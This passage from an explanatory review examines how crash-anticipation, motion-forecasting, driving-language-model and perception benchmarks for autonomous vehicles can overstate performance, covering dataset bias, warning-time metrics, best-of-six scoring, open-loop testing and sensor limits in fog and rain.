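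Many models reach an average precision above 99 per cent on CCD, but according to Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, these scores probably have little to do with crashes. The crash clips are mostly poor-quality YouTube videos, while the safe clips are sharp recordings from a separate driving collection. A network can tell them apart by picture quality alone, so the researchers left CCD out of their tests.

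Results published by Caselli, Trinci and colleagues (2026), in *FLaRA*, support this suspicion. They took two well-known models, DSTA and UString, in versions that had trained on CCD, and ran them on clips from four other collections. Both designs score above 99 per cent on CCD itself. Elsewhere their average precision was close to what random scoring would give:

| Test clips | Share with a crash | DSTA | UString |
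|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| DAD, selected clips | 4.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| DADA-2000, selected clips | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| DoTA, selected clips | 89.1% | 89.1% | 88.5% |

UString's errors seem to come more from its training footage than from its design. When Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan trained it on Nexar's own clips, it reached 73 per cent on Nexar's test set, where random scoring gives 50.

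### Labelling ordinary driving as dangerous

Zhao and colleagues found a related fault in how models learn, and it affects every collection. The usual method labels each frame of a crash video 1, for dangerous, and each frame of a safe video 0. Suppose a five-second clip shows a car pulling out 1.5 seconds before the crash. The first 3.5 seconds show ordinary driving, yet those frames are labeled 1, while almost identical frames in safe videos are labeled 0. Developers give errors on early frames less weight in training, which reduces the effect of the wrong labels but does not correct them.

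Zhao and colleagues replaced the vague label with the moment of impact, which an annotator can time exactly. Their model takes the last half-second of video, in five frames, and produces 20 scores. Each score is for a crash at a different moment, from 0.1 to 2.0 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. If the crash is 1.2 seconds away, the twelfth score should be 1 and the rest 0. If it is more than two seconds away, all 20 should be 0. The system raises an alarm when any score passes the threshold.

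### How early false alarms became long warnings

The usual way of measuring time-to-accident also gives models credit for false alarms. For example, a model might raise an alarm one second into a video because of a parked van. The car passes the van safely, but four seconds after the alarm a different vehicle runs a red light and hits the car. The usual method counts this as a four-second warning, although the alarm had nothing to do with the crash.

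Zhao and colleagues count a warning only once the "anomaly appears", the earliest moment at which human annotators saw a sign of the coming crash. They treat any earlier alarm as false and count a crash without an alarm as a warning of zero seconds. The average warning so defined cannot exceed the average interval between the annotated moment and the crash, which is 1.86 seconds on CAP, the larger part of MM-AU, and 1.66 seconds on the DADA part. Zhao and colleagues therefore attribute earlier claims of warnings longer than three seconds to the way those warnings were counted.

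Their own model gave an average of 0.86 seconds of warning on CAP and 0.88 on DADA when false alarms were limited to 10 per cent of safe clips. With a limit of 1 per cent, the averages fell to 0.44 and 0.52 seconds. Without any limit, they rose to 1.59 and 1.43 seconds, close to the ceiling, because an alarm that is on nearly all the time is bound to be on when a danger appears.

The accuracy of the ceiling depends on the annotations. Zhao and colleagues show four example videos in an appendix and say that annotators marked the anomaly too early in two and too late in a third. Corrected labels might move the averages by some tenths of a second, but they seem unlikely to add a second or more.

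Other papers contain good evidence of inflated warnings, sometimes without comment. In *Predict and Resist*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2025) removed the part of training that teaches their model to tell crash clips from safe ones. Average precision on CCD fell to 33.3 per cent, which is exactly the share of crash clips and no better than chance. Yet the average warning rose to 5.00 seconds, the full length of a clip and the longest in the comparison. Liu and colleagues do note that a longer warning is not necessarily better. DSTA and UString could not distinguish Nexar's crash clips from its safe ones, yet they "warned" of crashes 10.2 seconds ahead on average, in clips where the event came after 10.9 seconds.

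VAGNet's average warning on DAD is 4.41 seconds. Guan and colleagues place DAD's crashes 4.5 seconds into the clip, so on average the model has seen less than a tenth of a second of footage when it gives its warning. Liu and colleagues report an average of 4.59 seconds on the same collection, which is longer than the footage before the crash. The two papers share most of their authors, but they may have measured to different points in the clip.

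Guan and colleagues' model used 91 per cent of the available warning time on DAD, but only 63 per cent on a new collection of 6,000 clips, where it warned of a crash 1.99 seconds ahead on average. The researchers suggest that models overfit small collections, reacting quickly to recurring visual patterns, and that more varied footage makes them respond later, once there is real evidence of a coming crash.

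### How many crashes a model catches in time

An average warning time hides the crashes that a model misses, so Zhao and colleagues also measured detection rates at set intervals before impact. For "1.0 seconds", for example, the model saw video from 1.5 to 1.0 seconds before the crash. The table gives their results under two limits on the share of safe clips that may raise an alarm:

| Time before the crash | CAP, limit 10% | CAP, limit 1% | DADA, limit 10% | DADA, limit 1% |
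|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 67% | 34% | 57% | 12% |
| 1.0 seconds | 40% | 9% | 29% | 2% |
| 1.5 seconds | 21% | 2% | 14% | 0.7% |

Each figure averages the detection rate over all thresholds within the false-alarm limit, so the rate at exactly 10 per cent false alarms would be higher. Random alarms would score 5 per cent under the looser limit and 0.5 per cent under the stricter one. On DADA, the model therefore did hardly better than chance 1.5 seconds ahead under the stricter limit.

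The new model improves on older designs almost entirely in the last second before a crash. Half a second before impact, it detected 67 per cent of CAP's crashes under the 10 per cent limit, while the best older design that Zhao and colleagues retrained detected 42 per cent. At 1.5 seconds, they detected 21 and 20 per cent, and on DADA both detected 14 per cent. Some of this shortfall is due to the footage. If the first sign of danger appears less than two seconds before impact on average, many of the clips from 1.5 seconds ahead show nothing unusual yet.

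The experiment only partly supports the new labels. A baseline with the old labels detected 39 per cent of crashes on CAP half a second ahead. Changing the labels alone lowered this to 34 per cent. Keeping the old labels but processing several frames together, so that the network could detect movement, raised it to 56 per cent, and combining the two changes raised it to 67 per cent. Exact timing appears to help only if the network can already detect how fast things are moving.

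### Twelve false alarms a minute

Zhao and colleagues say that drivers would not accept more than one false alarm a minute. Their 10 per cent limit would allow 12, because the safe clips in the tests above last only half a second and a minute contains 120 of them. Even the 1 per cent limit allows 1.2. To meet the standard, a model could flag no more than about 0.8 per cent of safe half-seconds, and at that level it would detect very few crashes more than a second ahead.

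This calculation may overstate the number of false alarms. Neighbouring half-seconds look alike, so a truck that confuses the model for three seconds could produce six alarms in a row that a driver would hear as one. The paper describes its safe clips in a second way, as everything from the start of a video until the anomaly appears. If each clip lasts five seconds, the 10 per cent limit allows 1.2 false alarms a minute, as in the earlier example, which is close to the standard. A false-alarm rate per minute, measured over long stretches of uneventful driving, would have removed the doubt.

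Neither reading shows how many alarms would be correct on the road, where crashes are so rare that nearly all alarms would be false, even with a good model.

### Results from 2026

Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan trained VAGNet separately on each of four collections. It reached an average precision of 96.7 per cent on DoTA and 97.8 per cent on DADA-2000, but only 81.3 per cent on Nexar and 78.0 per cent on DAD. The Nexar score is probably more informative than the two higher ones because of how the safe clips were chosen. For DoTA and DADA-2000, the researchers cut them from quiet stretches of driving, whereas Nexar's dashcams save a recording when they detect hard braking or sudden acceleration. Nexar's safe clips therefore include many moments when something happened but no crash was close. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan reported that such cases are difficult, since a near pass and a crash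 can look almost the same from a dashcam.

Two other recent models start from V-JEPA 2, a network that learned about movement by filling in hidden parts of videos. BADAS, from the dashcam company Nexar, classifies the most recent dashcam footage. FLaRA, by Caselli and colleagues, predicts an internal description of the next two seconds of video and then classifies that prediction. During training, the software compares each predicted description with one computed from the frames that followed.

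Both models trained on Nexar's clips, and Caselli and colleagues then tested them on three collections that neither had used in training:

| Test clips | Crash / safe clips | Average precision, BADAS | Average precision, FLaRA | Ranking score, BADAS | Ranking score, FLaRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 672 / 672 | 85.2% | 86.6% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| DAD | 13 / 301 | 48.9% | 67.3% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
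| DADA-2000 | 75 / 38 | 98.0% | 97.3% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| DoTA | 327 / 40 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The ranking score (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen crash clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 50 per cent, whatever the share of crashes. By this measure, both models still performed well on unfamiliar footage, while DSTA and UString did not. That is real progress, but the footage was unfamiliar because it came from other people's dashcams and other cities. The clips still show ordinary collisions, and Caselli and colleagues kept only those that involved the filming car.

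FLaRA separated crash clips from safe ones better on DAD than on Nexar, but its average precision was lower on DAD because only one in 24 clips there contains a crash. Caselli and colleagues regard this proportion as close to real conditions, though crashes are far rarer in ordinary driving. FLaRA's 18-point lead over BADAS on DAD is also based on only 13 crashes, so scoring a few clips differently could shrink it considerably.

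Predicting the future helped most when the models had to decide well before the crash. On the Nexar dataset, FLaRA's lead over the other model in ranking score was 1.3 points at half a second before the event and 5.4 points at 1.5 seconds. Both models still did worse the earlier they had to decide.

Another way to improve forecasts is to add training footage. Guan and colleagues generated synthetic crash videos, using a language model to plan the vehicles' paths and an image generator to draw the scenes. Enlarging DAD's training set by 40 per cent with these clips raised their model's average precision from 85.8 to 90.1 per cent, while the same amount of extra real footage raised it to 90.9 per cent. Replacing 40 per cent of the real clips with synthetic ones lowered average precision to 83.8 per cent. The method is cheap, but it mostly produces more of what is already common, because the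 crashes follow preset types on typical road layouts and people discard any result that looks clearly unreasonable.

### A model that can wait before it warns

With a fixed threshold, a model must either alert or stay silent at every moment, even when the scene is ambiguous. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) adds a third option, "observe". Its model, VLAlert, selects one of the three every second. The selection also determines which frames the model processes next: widely spaced frames after "silent", closely spaced recent frames after "alert", and a mixture after "observe". VLAlert builds on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. Before each decision, the vision-language model writes a short note on the safety evidence, and smaller networks base the decision on its internal state as it writes.

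In tests on clips from Nexar, DoTA, DAD and DADA-2000, VLAlert raised an alert in 88.4 per cent of the videos with a crash or other dangerous event, compared with 88.2 per cent for an open version of BADAS. VLAlert was better at ranking dangerous seconds above safe ones, scoring 69 per cent against 61. But only 18.8 per cent of the seconds in which it alerted fell within the five seconds before an event, and the figure for BADAS was 18.4 per cent. VLAlert's other published scores imply that it alerted in roughly 40 per cent of the seconds when no alert was needed. A separate filter later merges the alerts into fewer warnings for the driver, but the published results don't include the false-alarm rate per minute after filtering.

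Five seconds is also a generous allowance. The model gets credit for alerts given well before a person would have seen anything wrong, and it learns to give them. This brings back part of the labelling problem that Zhao and colleagues described.

Wang and colleagues also tested VLAlert on 221 recordings in which a driver had taken over from a driver-assistance system. VLAlert alerted in the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7 per cent of them, compared with 74.2 per cent for BADAS. The 88.7 per cent is weak evidence of foresight, because a model that alerted at random in 40 per cent of all seconds would alert at least once in five seconds about 92 per cent of the time. A test on 2,211 clips of simulated crashes, seen from roadside cameras, has the same problem. VLAlert alerted in 88.9 per cent of the clips, but every clip contained a crash, so the test could not measure false alarms.

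The "observe" option helped slightly. When Wang and colleagues retrained the decision stage without it, average precision per second fell from 18.4 per cent to between 17.5 and 17.9 per cent.

### Adding noise to the picture

Dashcam collections contain some rain, glare and darkness, but Liu and colleagues tested poor images more systematically by adding artificial noise. Their model includes a denoiser, a component designed to restore the clean signal. With the strongest random noise, average precision fell from 99.8 to 91.6 per cent on CCD and from 95.7 to 92.9 per cent on A3D. The average warning time on CCD fell from 4.29 to 3.05 seconds. When the noise corrupted half of all pixels, average precision was 98.0 per cent on CCD and 91.6 per cent on A3D.

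Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but their choice of datasets undermines the claim. A model can score well on CCD by judging picture quality. Their version of A3D had 1,087 crash clips and 114 safe ones, so random scoring would give about 90.5 per cent, and a model that scores 91.6 per cent has lost nearly all its skill. The denoiser also made little difference. On CCD, a version without it scored 91.0 per cent under the strongest noise and 98.2 per cent at half that strength, slightly better than the full model's 98.0.

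Random speckle is also easier for a network to handle than the bad weather it stands in for. It leaves large shapes visible and changes from frame to frame, so the network can average much of it away. Averaging cannot recover what is behind dirt on a lens, because the dirt covers the same part of the picture in every frame.

### Dangers that a person can see coming

A test needs a rule for when a model should have detected the danger. Some datasets mark the first appearance of the vehicle that later causes the crash. This is objective but often too early, because that vehicle may drive normally for several seconds. Others mark the moment when the crash looks inevitable, but people disagree about when that is.

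Moura and colleagues asked ten annotators to mark a "time of alert" in each Nexar video, defined as the earliest moment when an attentive person could recognise the danger. They used the second-latest mark, so nearly all the annotators had seen the danger by then. This alert time came 1.6 seconds before the event on average, and never more than 4.5 seconds before. Using it makes scoring fairer because models aren't penalised for giving no alarm before the danger was recognisable. It also helps identify early alarms that were only lucky.

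Nexar's test set includes a clip ending 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event only if the annotators had already recognised the danger by then. A crash that they recognised just 0.8 seconds ahead appears only in the half-second test. High scores at 1.5 seconds therefore show how well models predict crashes that people can foresee that early, but not how well they predict sudden ones.

Caselli and colleagues think FLaRA detects danger before people do. On Nexar, its warnings come an average of 3.7 seconds before the event, while the annotators' alert in the same test clips comes 1.9 seconds before. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, the early alarms would all count as false. That rule could in principle be too strict, because a model might learn that certain following distances often lead to crashes and so warn long before anything looks wrong. But the 3.7 seconds is an average over all thresholds,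 including lax ones that also set off alarms in many safe clips. A version of FLaRA with most of its network left untrained warned even earlier, at 4.7 seconds, but was less accurate. Convincing evidence that a model detects danger before people do would have to show early alarms at a fixed threshold that rarely sets off alarms during safe driving.

The choice of videos narrows the test further. Moura and colleagues kept only events involving cars or trucks in which the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the filming car. They excluded events involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals or stationary objects, and required each event to be visible in the video. A car that drives into floodwater or hits a barrier in a closed lane would not qualify.

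### What a second of warning is worth

The same warning helps an automated driving system much more than a human driver because the system reacts faster. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to hear an alarm, look up and press the brake, while an automated system needs 0.2 seconds to respond. If the alarm comes one second before a crash at 50 kilometres an hour, the driver hits the obstacle at full speed. The automated system brakes for 0.8 seconds and, on a dry road, can slow to about 27 kilometres an hour, which removes about 70 per cent of the impact energy.

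On these assumptions, and under the 10 per cent limit, Zhao and colleagues' model would have given a driver barely enough time to touch the brake in about one in five CAP crashes. An automated system could have made some use of the warning in about two thirds of the crashes. Moura and colleagues point out that in a considerable share of Nexar's videos, the crash follows within a few frames of the first sign of danger, so only an automated system could respond.

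False alarms can also do more harm in an automated system, because a driver can ignore a beep, but a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may cause a collision. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan propose having the alarm make a self-driving car drive more defensively instead.

A self-driving car already tracks and forecasts the vehicles around it, so an alarm helps only if it comes before the car's own software reacts. These experiments can't show how often that would happen, because they all used recorded or simulated video. Most of the recordings also show people driving, some of whom crashed because they were looking elsewhere. A self-driving car monitors the road constantly, so it might have avoided those crashes without an alarm.

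## Forecasting tests: other road users in unusual traffic

A crash alarm gives a whole scene a single score, but an autonomous car needs a motion forecast to decide whether to slow down behind a cyclist near a parked van. On standard benchmarks, the best models' predictions now fall within about a metre of the recorded path on average. But that figure counts only the closest of several guesses, and most of the recorded traffic is routine.

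### From tracks and a map to weighted paths

A forecasting model receives each road user's size, type and track, which is a series of recent positions, speeds and headings. It also receives a map made of short line segments, with labels for traffic rules. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one network condenses the tracks and the map into a numerical summary of the scene. A second network turns the summary into a fixed number of alternative futures, often six. For each future, a final layer produces a list of positions and a confidence score, which is higher for more likely paths. The scores don't have to add up to 100 per cent, so they may do no more than rank the paths.

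Training is difficult because each recording contains only one future. If the cyclist swung out, the recording doesn't show that the cyclist might have stopped instead. Correcting all six paths towards the recorded one would make them converge, so developers usually correct only the closest path. The uncorrected paths often become near copies of one another, with no clear ranking by confidence.

Zhou and colleagues' model instead uses the earlier paths in its list when it produces later ones. Once one path matches the recording, training pushes the rest towards other possibilities. This spreads the six paths more widely, but the model still has to learn the possibilities from recorded traffic.

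### How six guesses can hide a bad forecast

Suppose a forecast is off by 0.5 metres after one second, 1 metre after two and 3 metres after three. Its average displacement error is the mean of these distances, 1.5 metres, and its final displacement error is the last, 3 metres. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the final error exceeds a limit. On the public benchmark Argoverse 2, the limit is 2 metres, according to *HiMAP* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model.

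When a model predicts six possible paths for a cyclist, researchers usually score only the one closest to the path the cyclist took. This avoids penalizing the model for including other paths the cyclist could have chosen, but it ignores the probability the model assigned to each path.

Suppose the cyclist swings out and is 30 metres further on after six seconds. Two models each produce five paths that stop behind the van, after ten metres, and one that swings out and ends half a metre from the cyclist's true position. They differ only in the probabilities:

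| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the swing | 3% | 60% |
| Final error, best of six paths | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Counts as a miss | No | No |
| Final error, likeliest path | About 20 m | 0.5 m |
| Best final error plus a penalty for low probability | 1.44 | 0.66 |

A car that relied on Model A's most likely path would keep its speed, yet the two models score the same on the usual measures. The last row uses Brier-minFDE, which *RetroMotion* (2025) defines as the best path's final error plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability of that path. The penalty can't exceed 1, so it barely changes between a probability of 3 per cent, where it is 0.94, and 0.3 per cent, where it is 0.99. That tenfold difference in risk could matter a great deal in deciding whether the car should slow down.

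If Model A gives a cyclist a 3 per cent chance of swinging out and the cyclist does so, that single recording can't prove the model wrong, because perhaps only three cyclists in 100 swing out at that spot. Researchers would have to collect many forecasts of 3 per cent and count how often they came true, but rare manoeuvres provide too few cases for that.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar roads

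Zhou and colleagues won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, in which a model forecasts interacting road users together. Their model's best joint forecast was off by 0.77 metres on average, and its miss rate was 38 per cent. On Argoverse 2, their miss rate was 14 per cent, meaning that in about one case in seven, none of the six predicted paths ended within two metres of where the road user went. The two rates are not directly comparable because the benchmarks define a miss differently. Joint forecasting is also harder, because the model has to be right about every road user at once.

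These averages are a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare manoeuvres. If one road user in 1,000 does something that the model always misses, the overall miss rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. In nuScenes, another widely used dataset, straight driving and regular turns make up about 90 per cent of manoeuvres, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that a planner can score well on nuScenes by extending the car's past motion, without using any camera images.

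Waymo's motion benchmark partly corrects for this. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an additional measure that checks the confidence scores across categories of movement, such as going straight and turning. But a car going straight on the wrong side of the road would probably fall into the same category as any other car going straight.

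Other tests use data from places where a model hasn't trained. In *UniTraj* (2024), researchers trained models separately on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion data, then tested each one on the other datasets. The MTR model did best on Argoverse 2 when it had trained on that dataset, and much worse when it had trained on either of the others. Models trained on Waymo's data transferred best, and models trained on nuScenes transferred worst.

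Differences in dataset size probably explain part of this order. Waymo's dataset has about 487,000 training scenes from six American cities, according to *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios and nuScenes has 1,000 scenes, according to the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

Accuracy also fell when the UniTraj team moved the AutoBot model between cities within the nuPlan dataset. Such a test is too easy if the supposedly new streets were in the training data. nuPlan and nuScenes share city maps, so the team that built the physics-guided model used only the Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan for training. A new city is also only mildly novel, because most of its traffic is as routine as anywhere else's.

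### Removing traffic that should not matter

A sound forecast shouldn't change when a parked car is removed from a distant car park. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waymo's motion data. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who might influence the car recording it. The team kept every road user marked by at least one person, on average 13 per cent of those present, and deleted the rest. Three types of model then forecast the recording car's path. The deletions should not have changed the right answer.

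The models' average errors rose by only 2 to 8 per cent because improvements partly offset larger errors elsewhere. One model's forecast improved in 43 per cent of cases. The average change in either direction was 0.07 to 0.23 metres, depending on the model, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. Most forecasts hardly moved, but some shifted by more than a metre, and the largest changes reached 8 metres. In one scene, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car had made.

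Deleting so many road users also leaves unusually empty streets, which may themselves be unfamiliar to the models. When the team deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones instead produced an average change of 0.145 metres, so the models distinguished between the two groups.

Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models partly infer where the road goes from other vehicles, although the map already shows it. They also suspect that the models learn to rely on coincidental details, such as the number of cars in a faraway car park. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one model's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its ordinary error from 0.90 to 0.82 metres. More training data also helped.

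The experiment did not test subtler disturbances, such as small errors in the positions of road users. It also used models from 2022 and forecast only the motion of the recording car, so the effect could be larger or smaller when current models forecast other road users.

### Recorded traffic cannot react

All these tests are open-loop, meaning the model's output doesn't affect what happens next. On the road, a forecast affects how the car drives, and other people respond to the car.

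Suppose that in a recording, a car slowed down behind a cyclist, who then swung out around a van. A new model predicts that the cyclist will stop, so a car using it would keep its speed. A real cyclist might see the car closing in and wait behind the van, which would make the forecast correct. But the recorded cyclist swings out whatever the new car does, so the forecast counts as an error. A model that predicts the swing is scored as correct, but the recording can't show whether the cyclist would still have swung out in front of a faster car.

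According to *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), a study from the National University of Singapore, this missing feedback creates a significant gap between accuracy on recordings and driving performance. Computing time also matters, because a very accurate forecast may arrive too late to be useful.

Open-loop tests also hide errors that build up. On the road, a car that drifts ten centimetres off course starts its next forecast from a slightly wrong position, but an open-loop test puts it back on the recorded path each time. Closed-loop tests avoid this by letting the model drive through a simulator. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, describes one such test, Fail2Drive, which has 100 standard routes and 100 rare ones, where animals cross or the road is fully blocked. But simulated road users must react believably, so the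 simulator must also forecast human behaviour.

### Models that reason in words

Vision-language-action models are meant to use broad knowledge of the world to better handle situations missing from their driving data. Such a model takes in camera images, generates a short text about the scene and what the car should do, and produces a path for the car. Nvidia's Alpamayo, for example, may output that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. The models' forecasts of other road users, however, often remain implicit.

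In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia trained small versions of its model on the same video clips, one with written explanations and another with paths only. On ordinary scenes, the best of six planned paths was on average 0.79 metres from the human driver's path with explanations and 0.83 metres without. On challenging scenes, the figures were 0.87 and 0.99 metres. The comparison is useful because the two versions differed mainly in the explanations, and the larger gain came where reasoning should help most. Even that gain was small, in a test that gave each model six attempts.

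Nvidia also had the model drive through 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. It left the road in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for the version without explanations, a difference of four or five scenarios. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, or by less than one scenario. When Nvidia left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the two versions averaged nearly the same distance between failures, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

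This test was only partly closed-loop, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements. Nvidia also excluded failures in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, where the simulated images become less reliable. A car might need to stray that far to get round a blocked road.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Xu and colleagues at Waymo built a larger test from real driving. Software searched the company's logs for unusual scenes, and people then removed those that were not rare enough. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, about 0.03 per cent of the driving qualified. The dataset has 4,021 segments, covering events and conditions such as road works, debris, flooded roads and cyclists losing control.

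For each scene, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one had to be acceptable. A model's path receives the score of the rated path that it follows closely enough. The score falls as the model's path departs from the rated ones, but never below 4. Outside teams entered their models in a 2025 challenge, and Waymo scored them:

| Entry | Method | Average score |
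|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language model that reasons in words | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model, which refines random paths | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Language model that reasons in words | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Language model that reasons in words | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |

Xu and colleagues consider the language models promising, but two of the three scored below UniPlan. Poutine's lead may also come more from training than from reasoning. Its developers used the challenge's score as the training reward, while AutoVLA's developers rewarded their model for staying close to the recorded path.

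The minimum score of 4 makes bad failures hard to see in an average. A model that turns right where every rated path turns left still scores 4. If it did this in one scene out of ten and scored 8.4 in the rest, it would average 7.96, almost level with Poutine. The test is also open-loop, because simulating realistic camera images for every scene would have taken too much computing power.

### Independent tests of stated reasons

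Most tests of language-based reasoning don't check whether the text changes the path, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Wagner and colleagues, an academic team led from Karlsruhe, did check. They collected 1,000 unusual scenarios over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at high speed, and ran public versions of seven driving models on the test portion without further training. Their score compares a planned path with several possible manoeuvres:

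| Model | Reasons in words | Mean score | Median score | Median distance from reference path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.50 | 6.79 m |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.50 | 5.51 m |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.50 | 12.57 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.50 | 7.92 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.50 | 2.72 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.50 | 2.67 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.50 | 1.91 m |

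The two Alpamayo models have the highest mean scores, but their median is no better than UniAD's. Scores between 3 and 5 are for paths that ignore the driving instruction or have the wrong speed, so even the best models often planned badly. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better, although AutoVLA scored below UniAD. The comparison can't show that reasoning is the cause, because the models also differ in size, age and training data. Nvidia drew on 80,000 hours of driving to train the first Alpamayo, while the public version of UniAD learned from part of nuScenes, which has only 1,000 scenes.

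Tests that change only the text reveal more about the cause. When Wagner and colleagues turned the text into nonsense, planning got only slightly worse. Removing the text helped some models and harmed others.

The models' planned paths also often didn't match what the models had written. Across ten driving and general-purpose models, the planned path left out at least one stated action in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios. Alpamayo 2's path matched all its stated actions in only 14 per cent of scenarios, though on average it matched 56 per cent of them.

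When a model's text and its planned path conflicted, the text usually described the better plan. For example, the text might describe slowing down and steering left because the right side of the lane is closed, while the path continues straight at the same speed. This failure occurs at the decision stage, after the model has recognised the hazard.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a similarly loose connection between Alpamayo 1.5's text and its path. They rewrote the decision in the text, for instance from nudging left to nudging right, and measured how much further the path moved than after a harmless rewording. It moved an average of 0.64 metres further, compared with a shift of 3.28 metres when they blanked the cameras. The text had some influence, and 0.64 metres is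 not negligible when a nudge within a lane may cover only about a metre.

The direction given in Alpamayo 1.5's unedited text matched the side on which its path ended in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's text and path matched in 187 of 202 scenes from another collection. Bends in the road may account for some of Alpamayo's mismatches, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

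These findings contrast with Nvidia's own consistency score, which rose from 0.62 to 0.85 after further training. Nvidia used a simple rule to compare the model's text with its path, and rewarded the model during training for satisfying the same kind of rule, so a high score is weaker evidence than a high score on an outside test would be. Training for accurate paths alone doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that did not fit their actions.

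Alpamayo 1.5's written decisions also seem to omit some of the manoeuvres that unusual traffic demands. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) collected 150 examples of the model's text and paths, from scenes chosen to cover as many kinds of decision as possible. None included a decision to move partly out of the lane around an obstacle, pull over to the kerb or abandon a sideways manoeuvre, because the model rarely or never writes such decisions. A driver may need to do any of these to make way for an ambulance.

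## Perception tests: bad weather, failed sensors and unfamiliar objects

Most forecasting tests start from accurate tracks of other road users. On the road, a car must build those tracks using its own sensors and a recognition model. Fog, dirt and darkness can impair the sensors, and the recognition model may have no label for an object ahead. If either fails, the forecasting model receives missing or misleading information about that object, however well it predicts paths.

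### What weather does to each sensor

A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Fog scatters some of an object's light away from the lens and scatters other light into it, so contrast and colour fade with distance. Drops on the glass distort part of the picture, and a low sun can push pixels to their maximum value, where they record no detail. At night the camera receives less light, so random noise makes up much more of the signal. *CoPT* (2025), a paper on adapting recognition models to new conditions, notes that lamps also light some parts of an object and hide others, whereas fog changes the picture more evenly.

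Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark, but its pulses have to cross fog twice, out and back. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of a light beam remains. If visibility is 50 metres, an echo from a car 25 metres ahead has travelled 50 metres, so 5 per cent of the light is left. From a car 50 metres ahead, only 0.25 per cent is left. This is consistent with measurements in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019), where two lidars reached 100 and 120 metres in clear air but only about 25 metres in fog with visibility below 50 metres.

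Raindrops and snowflakes also reflect light back to the sensor. A lidar can therefore report them as solid points, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a thesis on lasers. Software can delete isolated points close to the car, but it may also delete a thin branch or a cable.

Fog affects radar less than the other sensors because radar waves are much longer than fog droplets are wide, and mostly pass by them. At 77 gigahertz the waves are about 4 millimetres long, several hundred times the width of a typical droplet. But radar gives a coarser picture. Bijelic and colleagues' radar could separate directions one degree apart, or 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked car might merge with it.

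*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists snow and ice on a sensor's cover, which scatter light and weaken radio waves. Radar therefore loses some of its advantage. The paper also lists interference from other vehicles' lidars and radars, and salt and humidity that corrode the seals and let moisture in.

### Why a second sensor may not help

Cars carry several kinds of sensor so that one can detect what another misses. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100, independently of each other. Both would miss only one in 10,000. Now suppose each sensor misses nine pedestrians in ten in thick fog, which accounts for about 0.01 per cent of typical driving in North America, according to Bijelic and colleagues.

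If pedestrians are as common in fog as at other times, each sensor's overall miss rate rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent. But about 45 per cent of the pedestrians whom both sensors miss are now in fog. A developer who tested each sensor separately and multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the joint miss rate by almost half.

A third sensor that works in fog would keep all the sensors from failing together, provided it can recognise a pedestrian by itself. The network that combines the sensor data must also give more weight to whichever sensor is reliable in those conditions.

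### Recordings from real fog, snow and darkness

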